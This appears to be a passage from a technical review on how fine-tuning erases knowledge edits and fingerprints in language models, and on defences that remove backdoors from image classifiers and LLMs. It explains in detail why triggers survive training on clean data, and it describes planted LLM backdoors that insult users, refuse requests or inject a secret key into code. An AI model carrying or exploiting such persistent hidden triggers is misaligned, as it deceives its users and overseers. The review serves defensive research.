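A backdoor trigger is a special case because ordinary training data should not contain it. We can write the vector for a triggered image as c + t, where c comes from the image and t from the trigger. If every training input is perpendicular to t, a gradient step does not change the matrix's output for t. The same holds for earlier and later layers, as long as the trigger's signal stays distinct from ordinary features. Which layer holds the edit should then matter less for a backdoor than for a factual edit, and fine-tuning on clean data should often leave the backdoor in place.

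The backdoor can still stop working, because training changes the response to c. Suppose the correct class scores 3 higher than the attacker's class on a clean image, and the trigger adds 5 to the attacker's class score. The attacker's class then wins by 2. If fine-tuning raises the clean lead to 6, the correct class wins by 1, even though the trigger still adds 5. Changes to bias terms can have a similar effect, because a layer adds its biases to every input, including triggered images.

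The BERT experiments partly test this argument. Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that its representations of Wikipedia sentences changed much less than its representations of text from the training task. Wikipedia sentences share most of their vocabulary and grammar with the training text, so the representation of a trigger with no counterpart in the training data might change even less.

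## What ordinary fine-tuning does to edits

In theory, fine-tuning can ruin an edit by overwriting the edited matrix, shifting the key that reaches it, or changing how later layers use its value. Researchers test how often this happens by editing a language model, fine-tuning it on unrelated data without deliberately freezing any layer, and then repeating the questions whose answers they edited.

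### The largest test

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025). The 2026 version, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, expanded it to 254 configurations, each a combination of model, editor, test set, number of edits and kind of fine-tuning. The team inserted 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts from zsRE or CounterFact with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. They then trained the model with LoRA, DoRA or full fine-tuning on 170,000 commonsense questions, mostly multiple-choice ones on subjects such as everyday physics.

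The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A fifth, a distilled DeepSeek model, was excluded because at most 3.5% of 10,000 zsRE edits worked even before fine-tuning. The table shows efficacy for 100 edits in three of the models, leaving out Llama 3.1, which behaved much like Llama 2.

| Model and editor | zsRE before | After LoRA | After full | CounterFact before | After LoRA | After full |
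|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% | 97% | 83% | 97% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 97.2% | 67.8% | 18.0% | 100% | 96% | 19% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% | 100% | 94% | 47% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% | 100% | 66% | 48% |

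After full fine-tuning, AlphaEdit's efficacy on zsRE fell from 93.3% to 21.8% in Llama 2 but only from 99.3% to 98.5% in GPT-J. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's larger MLP matrices make its edits more robust. That explanation is weak because GPT-2 XL has much smaller matrices than either model, and full fine-tuning did not damage its MEMIT edits.

The other factors do not have consistent effects either. LoRA damaged edits more than full fine-tuning did in GPT-J, but much less in Llama 2. AlphaEdit's edits were usually more fragile than MEMIT's, most clearly in Llama 2, but with 1,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, LoRA left AlphaEdit at 89% and MEMIT at 78%. Larger batches of edits tended to fare worse. With MEMIT, zsRE and LoRA, GPT-2 XL kept 73% of its initial efficacy after 100 edits, 56% after 1,000 and 32% after 10,000. Llama 2 kept all of its initial efficacy after 10,000 edits,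 though fewer than half of those edits had worked initially.

Unedited Llama 2 prefers the false answer in 20% of the CounterFact cases, so the 19% for AlphaEdit in GPT-2 XL probably means that hardly any edits were left. The 48% for Llama 2 is harder to interpret. Excluding one unreliable row, its efficacy on CounterFact after full fine-tuning was between 47% and 49% regardless of the editor or the number of edits. A model with no preference between the two answers would score 50%. Full fine-tuning may therefore have disturbed Llama 2's factual answers in general, in which case the score does not mean that half of the edits survived.

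These experiments don't give a single meaningful survival rate, because an average would depend mostly on which configurations it included. Cheng and colleagues took their training settings from earlier work on LoRA and DoRA and did not train every model to the same level of skill, so some of the difference between models may come from how strongly the training changed each one. They repeated some runs with new random seeds but compared only the scores on the commonsense tasks, so run-to-run variation in edit survival is unknown.

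The published averages contain errors. The mean loss of efficacy is given as 28.7% for LoRA and 29.9% for DoRA, but the LoRA and DoRA headings in the table of losses are swapped relative to the main results. With the headings corrected, LoRA removes slightly more efficacy than DoRA. The Llama 2 row for 1,000 MEMIT edits on CounterFact is identical to the zsRE row. For 100 AlphaEdit edits on zsRE, the DoRA figures for GPT-J and Llama 2 match the figures before fine-tuning to two decimal places, which also looks like a copying error. Individual cells are safer evidence than the averages, especially where neighbouring cells agree with them.

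### Counting the edits that flip

Fine-tuning can break some edits and make failed ones work, and the change in efficacy shows only the net effect. Suppose an editor makes 100 edits and 90 work. Fine-tuning then breaks 20 of the 90 and makes 5 of the 10 failures work. Efficacy falls by 15 points, from 90% to 75%, although 20 edits have stopped working.

Cheng and colleagues therefore introduced the edit flip ratio, the share of edits that work before fine-tuning but fail after it. In the text, they define it as the number of flipped edits divided by the number of successful ones, which gives 22% in this example, but their formula divides by all edits, which gives 20%. The difference is small when nearly every edit works at first, as in GPT-J.

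The idea is sound, but the reported ratios do not fit the efficacy scores. The fall in efficacy equals the share of edits that flipped minus the share that began to work, so the share that flipped can never be smaller than the fall. Yet for 1,000 MEMIT edits on zsRE in GPT-J, LoRA lowered efficacy by 14.6 points with a flip ratio of 5.5%. A likely reason is that the zsRE scores give partial credit by averaging over the tokens of each answer, since counting the successes among 100 edits cannot give a score of 99.07%.

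On CounterFact, by contrast, the flip ratio exceeds the drop in efficacy. After 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, LoRA lowered efficacy by 4.8 points, but the flip ratio was 22.4%. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gaps to edits that began to work during fine-tuning. Only 0.9% of these edits had failed beforehand, so this can explain less than one point of the 17.6-point gap. The flip ratio may use a stricter test of success than efficacy does. Many answers may have changed while efficacy stayed high, but the figures are too inconsistent to show how many.

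### Edited facts and pre-trained facts

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts that nobody edited, so the loss of edits is more informative when compared with the loss of unedited facts. Wen and Zhang made this comparison by inserting 50 false facts from CounterFact and tracking 100 true facts that the model had learned in pre-training. For both sets, they chose facts where the model's correct answer led the runner-up by at least 10 percentage points. ROME, MALMEN and brief training of one layer inserted one fact at a time, and MEMIT inserted ten. They continued each edit until it worked, so the edits started with a 100% success rate.

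GPT-2 XL then went through four kinds of fine-tuning, each with its own stopping rule:

| Kind | Training data | Training stopped at |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 60,000 samples of web text | A loss below 3.1 |
| Facts | 3,000 CounterFact facts that the model did not know | 70% accuracy |
| Classification | 25,000 film reviews | 95% accuracy |
| Instructions | 10,000 questions with answers | A loss below a fixed value |

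Within each kind, every edited model was trained until it reached the same loss on the new task, however many steps this took. This makes the editors easier to compare than a fixed training time would, although two models may still have changed by different amounts.

The pre-trained facts stayed near 80% throughout, while the edited facts usually fell below that. The 80% needs some care. Editing alone lowered the score for pre-trained facts from 100% to about 80%, and fine-tuning then removed few more. Fine-tuning an unedited model led to about the same level. Perhaps a fifth of these facts were so weakly held that almost any disturbance removed them. The fair comparison is therefore between a loss of about 20 points for pre-trained facts and the whole loss for edited ones. Instruction tuning of Llama 3 8B gave these results:

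| Facts still correct or still edited | ROME | One-layer training | MALMEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts | 37.4% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Pre-trained facts | 82.4% | 83.1% | 81.7% |

With only 50 edited facts, the 18-point difference between one-layer training and MALMEN could partly be chance, but the 44-point difference between ROME and MALMEN is too large for that.

In the runs on plain text, edited answers survived fine-tuning less well than pre-trained answers, even though they started with a higher average probability (above 99%, compared with about 60%).

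How well edits survived also depended on the kind of training data. In GPT-2 XL, the ROME and MEMIT edits survived worst in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning. But when the training data were other facts from CounterFact, ROME's edits survived best and MALMEN's did comparatively badly. Wen and Zhang suggest that a ROME edit ties the new answer to CounterFact's short sentence format, so training in the same format disturbs the edit less.

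In a related comparison, Cheng and colleagues replaced the commonsense questions with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Efficacy was lower with HotpotQA in five of six settings, by up to 14 points (75.6% against 89.9%) for 100 MEMIT edits in GPT-J. They suspect that training data rich in knowledge does more harm to edits. The ROME result suggests that this depends on the editor and the format, since the CounterFact training data also consisted entirely of facts.

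### What a lost edit leaves behind

Wen and Zhang tracked one edit during fine-tuning on plain text. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Apple", and removed any training text that contained the main words of the prompt.

| Stage | Most probable answers |
|---|---|
| Before editing | Microsoft 25.8%, Nokia 20.1% |
| After editing | Apple 99.2%, Nokia 0.4% |
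| 0.4 epochs | Apple 29.7%, Intel 17.9% |
| 0.8 epochs | Intel 18.3%, Apple 12.6% |
| 1.2 epochs | Intel 17.0%, Nokia 5.1%, Apple 4.9% |
| 1.6 epochs | Intel 25.4%, Nokia 21.0% |
| 2 epochs | Intel 24.7%, Nokia 14.7% |

Most of the edit's effect disappeared within the first half epoch, but "Microsoft" never returned to the top three. This fact was weak to start with, since Microsoft's lead over Nokia was smaller than the 10 points the main test required. But the 50 edits together followed the same pattern. The probability of the new answer fell quickly, related words became more probable, and the probability of the original answer stayed low.

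Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME erases old knowledge well. Another explanation is possible, because even an edit that fine-tuning pushes straight back towards the old value can pass through a third answer on the way. Suppose the model's scores for the three companies change as follows:

| State of the edit | Microsoft | Intel | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 1 | −6 |
| Full edit | −6 | 1 | 3 |
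| Half undone | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

The edit swaps the scores of Microsoft and Apple and leaves Intel's unchanged. When fine-tuning has undone half of this swap, Intel has the highest score, even though fine-tuning has not raised it. So a model that doesn't give the old answer has not necessarily lost the old knowledge.

Cheng and colleagues sorted individual cases by hand. Some edits were stable, some were erased, and others were emergent, meaning they failed at first and began to work after fine-tuning.

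| Outcome | Fact | Original answer | Target | After editing | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Religion of Edwin of Northumbria | Christianity | Islam | Islam | Islam |
| Erased | Where Laurent Cars worked | Paris | Philadelphia | Philadelphia | London |
| Erased | Origin of the programme *Savdhaan India* | India | Poland | Poland | India |
| Emergent | Native language of Symeon of Polotsk | Russian | French | Russian | French |

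They attribute the emergent edits to conflicts between edits in the same batch. One edit may raise the probability of "French" while another, with a different language as its target, lowers it. If fine-tuning erases the second edit, the first can start to work. They also observe that stable edits tend to have common words as targets, such as "English" and "piano", while erased edits tend to have rarer ones, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. But they give only a handful of examples, and the targets of the erased edits include "Poland" and "Philadelphia", which are not rare.

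These cases show that fine-tuning a model to remove a harmful edit may only replace one false answer with another. A recipient therefore cannot conclude that the model is correct again just because the planted answer is gone.

### Late edits and learned editors

MALMEN's edits often survived fine-tuning best. Depth might explain this, because Wen and Zhang applied MALMEN to the last six layers of each model and the other editors to early layers. However, the three ways an edit can fail do not by themselves predict that later edits last longer.

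The method might equally explain it, since MALMEN also differs from ROME in how many layers it edits, which tokens it writes at, and its use of a trained auxiliary network. Wen and Zhang tested ROME and one-layer training at different layers, but only early ones, and retention hardly changed. Separating the effects of depth and method would require running ROME in late layers and MALMEN in early ones under the same fine-tuning.

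*From Construction to Injection* (2025) offers a newer, partial check. It compares AlphaEdit with RLEdit, a learned editor, in three recent models. In Llama 3.2 3B, RLEdit changed layers 9 to 13 and 16 to 22, while AlphaEdit changed layers 13 to 17, so their average depths were similar. Li, Yi and colleagues inserted ten short phrases with fixed responses, then trained each model with LoRA on 6,000 examples of either general instructions or mathematics. The table also includes FPEdit, an editor designed to make edits that last.

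| Model | Editor | Before | After instructions | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | AlphaEdit | 77.2% | 41.0% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RLEdit | 100% | 74.4% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | FPEdit | 97.6% | 50.4% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 7B | AlphaEdit | 16.0% | 11.4% | 11.8% |
| Mistral 7B | RLEdit | 98.2% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Mistral 7B | FPEdit | 80.0% | 33.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | AlphaEdit | 56.8% | 46.2% | 53.2% |
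| Qwen3 8B | RLEdit | 99.0% | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | FPEdit | 99.6% | 66.2% | 72.6% |

RLEdit scored higher after fine-tuning in every case, and Li and colleagues conclude that learned editors are more robust because locate-then-edit methods concentrate the change in fewer weights. But RLEdit had much of that lead before fine-tuning. AlphaEdit kept a larger share of its initial score than RLEdit did in Qwen3 (81% and 94%, against 75% and 71%) and in Llama 3.2 after fine-tuning on mathematics (78% against 61%). RLEdit was clearly better at inserting these phrases, but its advantage in keeping them is less certain, so MALMEN's good results still have no settled explanation.

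### Edits designed to last

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FPEdit*, adapted AlphaEdit to insert fingerprints, which are secret phrases with fixed responses that let an owner recognise a copy of a model. A fingerprint is useless if fine-tuning the copy removes it. They inserted ten such pairs, for example "MODEL OWNER" with the response "MICROSOFT", then trained four models on three sets of instructions, with up to 52,000 examples each, for three epochs. Between 94% and 100% of the responses were correct after full fine-tuning, and between 96% and 100% after LoRA. Qwen2.5 14B scored 98% before LoRA training and 98% or 99% afterwards.

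These figures are far higher than those for ordinary facts. Wang and colleagues measured at least 97% in Llama 2 after full fine-tuning. In the same model, only 48% of the AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact passed Cheng and colleagues' test, even though that test is more lenient. Part of the reason may be the phrases rather than the editor. As a control, Wang and colleagues inserted the same ten pairs by ordinary training. Only 72.8% of the responses were correct at first, compared with 78.0% after full fine-tuning and 74.3% after LoRA, so these responses also lasted, although the training was not designed to make them last. Short phrases in capital letters are probably rare in instruction data, so fine-tuning may do little to change the response to them, as with a backdoor trigger.

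Li and colleagues found that even edits designed to last can be lost. In their tests, only 33% to 73% of FPEdit's responses were still correct after fine-tuning. They used different models from Wang and colleagues and edited layers between 10 and 17 rather than layers 3 to 8. They also chose the highest learning rate at which training remained stable, to make the test severe. Retention therefore depends on the training recipe as much as on the editor, but because the models, layers and learning rates all differ, the comparison does not show which of them caused the losses.

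Li and colleagues also propose their own editor, MCEdit, which accepts any of five responses to each phrase. After fine-tuning, it scored between 56% and 100%, usually higher than the editors it builds on. The scores are not directly comparable, because accepting five responses makes success easier and the phrases also differed. Li and colleagues isolated the benefit of accepting several responses only in an experiment that used pruning, which deletes weights, so it is unclear how much this helps against fine-tuning.

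Wang and colleagues ran a harder test on Llama 2 using 50 epochs of MEraser, which tries to remove unknown fingerprints by training the model on deliberately mismatched questions and answers. FPEdit's score fell from 100% to 81% in the first ten epochs and to 77% after 30, then stayed there. Steady decay would have continued, so some of the ten pairs were apparently much more robust than others.

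Edits to image generators can fade in the same way. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) tested edits that change what text-to-image models draw, such as making the prompt "Professor McGonagall" produce Meryl Streep instead of Maggie Smith. Fine-tuning weakened these edits in both models tested, and it often reversed edits meant to reduce social bias. The weakness is therefore not specific to language models or to the MLP edits of MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

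### Why edits fade

Wen and Zhang propose that edits are fragile because they come from a single phrasing, whereas the model learned its other facts from many sentences. MALMEN's results fit this idea, since its training involves rephrased questions. The survival of ROME's edits when the training data had the same format fits it too. FPEdit is a counterexample, because it ties each response to one exact phrase without context, yet its edits lasted very well in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Both studies also tested the edits with the same prompts they had used to make them, which should favour narrow edits. Narrow phrasing may contribute to the loss of edits, but it is not enough to cause it.

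The same difficulty applies to the suggestion that AlphaEdit's edits fade because they lie in little-used directions. FPEdit uses the same kind of projection as AlphaEdit, and AlphaEdit's own edits to GPT-J survived full fine-tuning almost as well as MEMIT's. AlphaEdit's fragility in Llama 2 must therefore depend on the model or the training as well as the direction of the edit.

Cheng and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' activations, the vectors that each layer produces. They took 80 prompts, half about edited facts and half from the fine-tuning tasks, and measured how far editing, fine-tuning, or both moved the vectors from those of the original model. Fine-tuning moved them much further than editing did, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. When a model was edited and then fine-tuned, its vectors ended up close to those of a model that was only fine-tuned. They conclude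 that the broad shift from fine-tuning can overwrite the small, local shift from the edit.

The same measurements would appear even if the edit were intact. Suppose an edit moves a vector by (1, 0) and fine-tuning moves it by (0, 5), for a total shift of (1, 5). The total has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the fine-tuning shift and only 0.20 with the edit's shift, yet it still contains the edit's whole contribution. Whether the answer survives depends on how later layers respond to that contribution, and the size and direction of the total shift do not show that response.

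The mixture of prompts may also exaggerate the effect. When Cheng and colleagues mapped GPT-J's activations separately for each kind of prompt, the fine-tuned models stood apart from the others on prompts from the fine-tuning tasks, but all the models overlapped on prompts about edited facts. Much of the large shift may therefore reflect the new tasks rather than the edited facts.

Comparing edits gives more direct evidence. Cheng and colleagues sampled 20 prompts for stable edits and 20 for erased ones in each setting, and found that the stable edits had moved the activations further at the time of editing in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2. When an edit causes a larger shift, fine-tuning may have to reverse more of it before the answer changes. But the samples are small, and the edits differed in other ways, such as how common the target word was. To test this explanation, researchers would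 have to insert the same fact with weaker and stronger edits and then apply identical fine-tuning.

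## Removing backdoors by re-tuning part of a network

For a recipient who does not know the trigger, the defence that takes the least effort is to train the network a little further on clean data. In some trials this removes the backdoor within one epoch, but in others the backdoor still works after a hundred. Much of the difference comes from which layers the defender changes, how large the training steps are, and whether training on clean data changes the weights that carry the backdoor at all.

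### Why clean data can miss a backdoor

Some units in a backdoored network respond only to the trigger. Let t be the strength of the trigger in an image, 0 for a clean image and 1 for a triggered one, and consider a unit with the output

h = max(0, 4t − 2).

The output h is 0 for a clean image and 2 for a triggered one. Suppose the head multiplies h by 3 and adds the result to the score of the attacker's class. The trigger then raises this score by 6.

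Training on clean images cannot change the three numbers 4, −2 and 3, no matter how many images or epochs are used. The gradient for the 3 is the error multiplied by h, which is zero. The gradients for the 4 and −2 are also zero, because they pass back through the unit, whose output stays at zero when its input changes slightly. This is the extreme case of the overlap calculation for edited matrices, with an overlap of exactly zero.

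Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, found units like this in the last convolutional layer of a face-recognition network. Its backdoor caused the network to identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. Their defence, fine-pruning, was an early answer to the problem of silent units:

1. Run the network on clean images and record the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer.
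2. Delete units one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images falls below a set limit.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

Deletion alone lowered the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for the sunglasses and from 77% to 13% for a noise pattern in spoken digits. But an attacker can defeat deletion by making the trigger and ordinary inputs use the same units. Fine-tuning should then work better, because those units are active on clean data and receive a gradient. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the two steps and tested the combination against both kinds of backdoor.

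| Backdoor | Attack success before | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, separate units | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, shared units | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, separate units | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, shared units | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, separate units | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, shared units | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign figures stay high partly because any wrong sign counted as a success for the attacker.

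The account of silent units fits the traffic-sign task well but not the other two. Fine-tuning alone removed the sunglasses backdoor, even though clean faces barely activated its units. The speech backdoor survived fine-tuning slightly better when it shared units with ordinary inputs, the opposite of what the account predicts. Units that look silent on average may still respond to a few clean images, and training elsewhere in the network can increase the correct class's lead. The two groups of units are also less distinct than they first appeared, because later measurements show that most convolutional filters respond to the trigger to some extent, as Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) note in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*.

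### Tuning only the head

Re-tuning the head takes little compute and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) compared it with tuning other parts of the same networks. They poisoned 10% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then tuned each network for 100 epochs on roughly 500 clean images, about 1% of the size of the training set. The table covers the BadNets attack, which adds a small patch to an image, and the Blended attack, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image.

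| Part tuned | BadNets success | Clean accuracy | Blended success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.0% | 100% | 94.1% |
| Whole network | 4.9% | 85.9% | 4.8% | 87.6% |
| Everything except the head | 5.0% | 85.6% | 4.9% | 87.2% |
| Head, ordinary gradient | 98.3% | 90.2% | 97.3% | 93.5% |
| Head, natural gradient | 1.9% | 88.3% | 0.4% | 91.2% |

The last row is their own method, natural gradient fine-tuning. It replaces the usual step with

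θ ← θ − αF⁻¹∇L,

where θ holds the weights of the head, α is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the error. F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the predictions on clean images are to each weight and each pair of weights. The inverse makes steps larger in directions that hardly affect those predictions. A penalty also keeps each weight near its old value, more strongly if clean predictions depend on it. Over 13 kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, the method lowered the average attack success rate from 99.3% to 4.3% and clean accuracy from 91.6% to 88.3%. The worst case was a composite backdoor, which still succeeded 24.6% of the time.

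Slow progress is a more likely reason for the ordinary gradient's failure than the one Karim and colleagues give, which is that it gets stuck in a poor local minimum when only one layer can move. Fitting a linear head to fixed features with their error measure is a convex problem, so all local minima are equally good. When they extended ordinary head tuning to 2,500 epochs, the success rate of Blended fell to 7.1%, although that of BadNets was still 82.3%.

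The natural gradient speeds this up. Suppose clean images activate an ordinary feature with strength 1 and the trigger's feature with strength 0.1. For an error of 1, the gradients for the two weights are 1 and 0.1, so an ordinary gradient step changes the trigger's weight a tenth as much as the other. The corresponding entries of F are proportional to the squares, 1 and 0.01. If we ignore the interaction between the weights, dividing the gradients by these entries gives a step of 1 for the ordinary weight and 10 for the trigger's. The weight for a feature that is exactly zero on every clean image would still receive no update.

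Larger ordinary steps can have a similar effect. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tuned only the head with learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7, where Karim and colleagues used 0.01. At poisoning rates of 10% and 20%, the attack success rate fell below 5%, and clean accuracy dropped by at most 2.5 points. The networks and clean sets also differed somewhat, so the step size may not explain all of the difference in results.

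### When the trigger is already in the features

At lower poisoning rates the same head tuning failed completely. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% or 0.5% of the training images, Min and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of about 90% before tuning and 91% afterwards. They attribute this to the features that the earlier layers compute. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label trucks as frogs. The head's rows are (1, 0, 3) for frog and (0, 1, 0) for truck, and the trigger can enter the features in two ways:

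| Image | Trigger has its own feature | Trigger imitates a frog |
|---|---|---|
| Clean frog | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Clean truck | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Truck with trigger | (0, 3, 2) | (3, 0, 0) |

If the trigger has its own feature, the triggered truck scores 6 as a frog and 3 as a truck. Changing the weight of 3 in the frog row to 0 reduces its frog score to 0 and leaves the scores of both clean images unchanged. If the trigger imitates a frog, the triggered truck has the same features as a real frog. Every head then gives the two images the same scores, so tuning the head cannot correct the triggered truck without misclassifying the real frog.

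Tuning the head is therefore enough when the trigger has its own feature and clean images activate that feature at least weakly. Min and colleagues support this with two-dimensional maps of the features for the Blended attack. At a 10% poisoning rate, triggered images formed a separate group, while at 1% they mixed with clean images of the attacker's target class. Such maps distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive.

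Sha, He and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, using a backdoored encoder, a network that supplies features to a classifier somebody else trains. The backdoor gives triggered images nearly the same features as one chosen target image. When they trained only a new classifier on top of the encoder, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. When they trained the encoder too, the rate fell to 12.7% within one epoch.

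Allowing the earlier layers to train is not always enough, however, because small training steps can leave the backdoor in place.

### Larger steps through the whole network

Sha and colleagues found that backdoors also persisted in CIFAR-10 classifiers that recipients would use without adapting them to a new task. They fine-tuned every layer on clean data for 100 epochs at a conventional learning rate, and the Blended attack still succeeded 97.8% of the time. Raising the learning rate to 0.1 removed backdoors within one epoch but lowered accuracy on clean data.

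Super-fine-tuning alternates between large and small steps. For the first ten epochs, the learning rate repeatedly climbs steadily from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back. After that, it rises only to 0.001. The large steps disrupt the backdoor, and the small ones restore accuracy on clean images. Super-fine-tuning lowered the Blended attack's success rate from 99.7% to about 8%, roughly the level of a ten-class network without a backdoor, and clean accuracy after tuning was 93.7%.

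The method needs far more clean data than head tuning. The main experiments used the whole training set, though 20% of it, or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, was enough in most cases. With 10%, the Blended attack still succeeded 95.4% of the time. Raising the maximum learning rate to 0.3 fixed this, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.9% to 88.1%.

The learning rate may also explain why papers disagree about whether full fine-tuning works. Karim and colleagues removed the Blended backdoor by tuning the whole network on only 500 images at a learning rate of 0.01, but clean accuracy fell by 6.5 points. Results for fine-tuning as a defence are hard to interpret without the learning rate and the loss in clean accuracy.

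### A new head and shifted features

Another way to disrupt the earlier layers is to remove the head they feed into. Min and colleagues tested several versions of this on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over four kinds of backdoor at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Part tuned | Starting head | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Head | Original | 90.9% | 94.4% |
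| Whole network | Original | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| Whole network | Random | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| Everything except the head | Random | 15.1% | 91.8% |

Re-tuning with a random head removed backdoors better when Min and colleagues kept the head frozen. The earlier layers then have to produce new features that suit the head, whereas a trainable head can adapt to the old features, including those of the backdoor. Freezing the head lowers clean accuracy, because a random head classifies poorly.

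Feature shift tuning is a compromise between the two. It starts from a random head and trains the whole network, but adds a penalty α⟨w, w₀⟩ to the error. This is α times the dot product of the new head's weights, w, and the old head's weights, w₀. If the old row for a class was (1, 0), the row (1, 0) adds α to the error, (0, 1) adds nothing, and (−1, 0) subtracts α. The new head can thus learn the task without returning to its old weights. After every step, the method rescales the head to its original size, since the penalty could otherwise fall without limit as the weights grew.

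Min and colleagues re-tuned on 1,000 clean images, 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, for ten epochs. They report that as few as 50 images gave good results. Over 19 combinations of backdoor and poisoning rate, the average attack success rate fell from 87.8% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder task with 200 classes, attack success fell from 95.4% to 0.2%, but accuracy fell from 85.2% to 79.7%.

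Natural gradient fine-tuning performed worse in the same tests, leaving an average attack success rate of 15.0% on CIFAR-10 and 45.4% on Tiny ImageNet. The worst CIFAR-10 results, above 50%, were for a backdoor whose poisoned images keep their correct labels. Tuning the head with a better optimiser therefore helps, but it cannot compensate for features that already contain the trigger.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about targeted edits, because they use backdoors learned in training, which can involve every layer. Replacing the head with random weights would remove any edit confined to the head, as nearly all the edits that language models made to image classifiers were. Tuning the existing head might leave the edit in place, for the same reasons that trained backdoors survive.

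### An independent comparison

Authors usually test a defence under conditions that suit it. Dunnett and colleagues instead tested 16 defences under the same range of conditions, covering eight backdoors, three image datasets, four network designs and three poisoning rates. They gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated each test with ten random selections, totalling 122,236 experiments.

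Most newer methods did not clearly beat plain fine-tuning or fine-pruning, both from 2018. No other pruning method improved on fine-pruning's typical results. Feature shift tuning had a slightly lower typical attack success rate than plain fine-tuning but was worse at restoring the correct answer. Only two methods, FT-SAM and SAU, improved on plain fine-tuning in both respects, with some loss of clean accuracy. FT-SAM trains the network to keep its accuracy when the weights shift slightly. SAU generates image disturbances that behave like triggers and trains the network to ignore them. The comparison did not include natural gradient fine-tuning or super-fine-tuning.

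The amount of clean data mattered a great deal for the tuning methods. With fewer images per class, they lost more clean accuracy and restored fewer correct answers. The poisoning rate made little difference to most methods, which conflicts with Min and colleagues' finding that backdoors are much harder to remove at low rates. Wide variation in the survey's other conditions may have hidden part of this effect, and the lowest rate it tested was 1%, not 0.5%.

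The defence's settings are also hard to choose. Min and colleagues set the penalty α to 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for Tiny ImageNet. They report that results change little over a wide range of values, but a defender without the trigger cannot check this. Such a defender can measure only clean accuracy, and tuning for that favours gentle defences that may leave the backdoor intact.

### Backdoors in language models

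*BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), covers eight attacks on six language models and includes seven defences. Existing defences were largely ineffective in its tests, especially against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared newer defences in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, using two models with about 4 billion parameters each. They planted backdoors that made the model insult the user, refuse a request or insert a secret key into code, and they used two kinds of trigger for each backdoor. The table gives the average attack success rates.

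| Defence | Needs the trigger | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger in clean examples | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

CROW trains the model to keep its internal vectors similar from one layer to the next. It worked well on Gemma but reduced the model's measured capability by 14.8%. BD-VAX compares clean and backdoored versions of the model to find suspicious components, suppresses those components, and then fine-tunes the model.

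For fine-tuning on clean data, the averages were near 67%, but the standard deviation across the six attacks was more than 40 points. Most backdoors therefore either survived almost intact or almost disappeared, and hardly any were near the average.

Adding the trigger to clean examples activates the silent units during training. This nearly eliminated the insults and the refusals, but code injection still succeeded in 84% to 92% of cases. The examples came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and probably contained too little programming to activate a backdoor that acts only when the model writes code.

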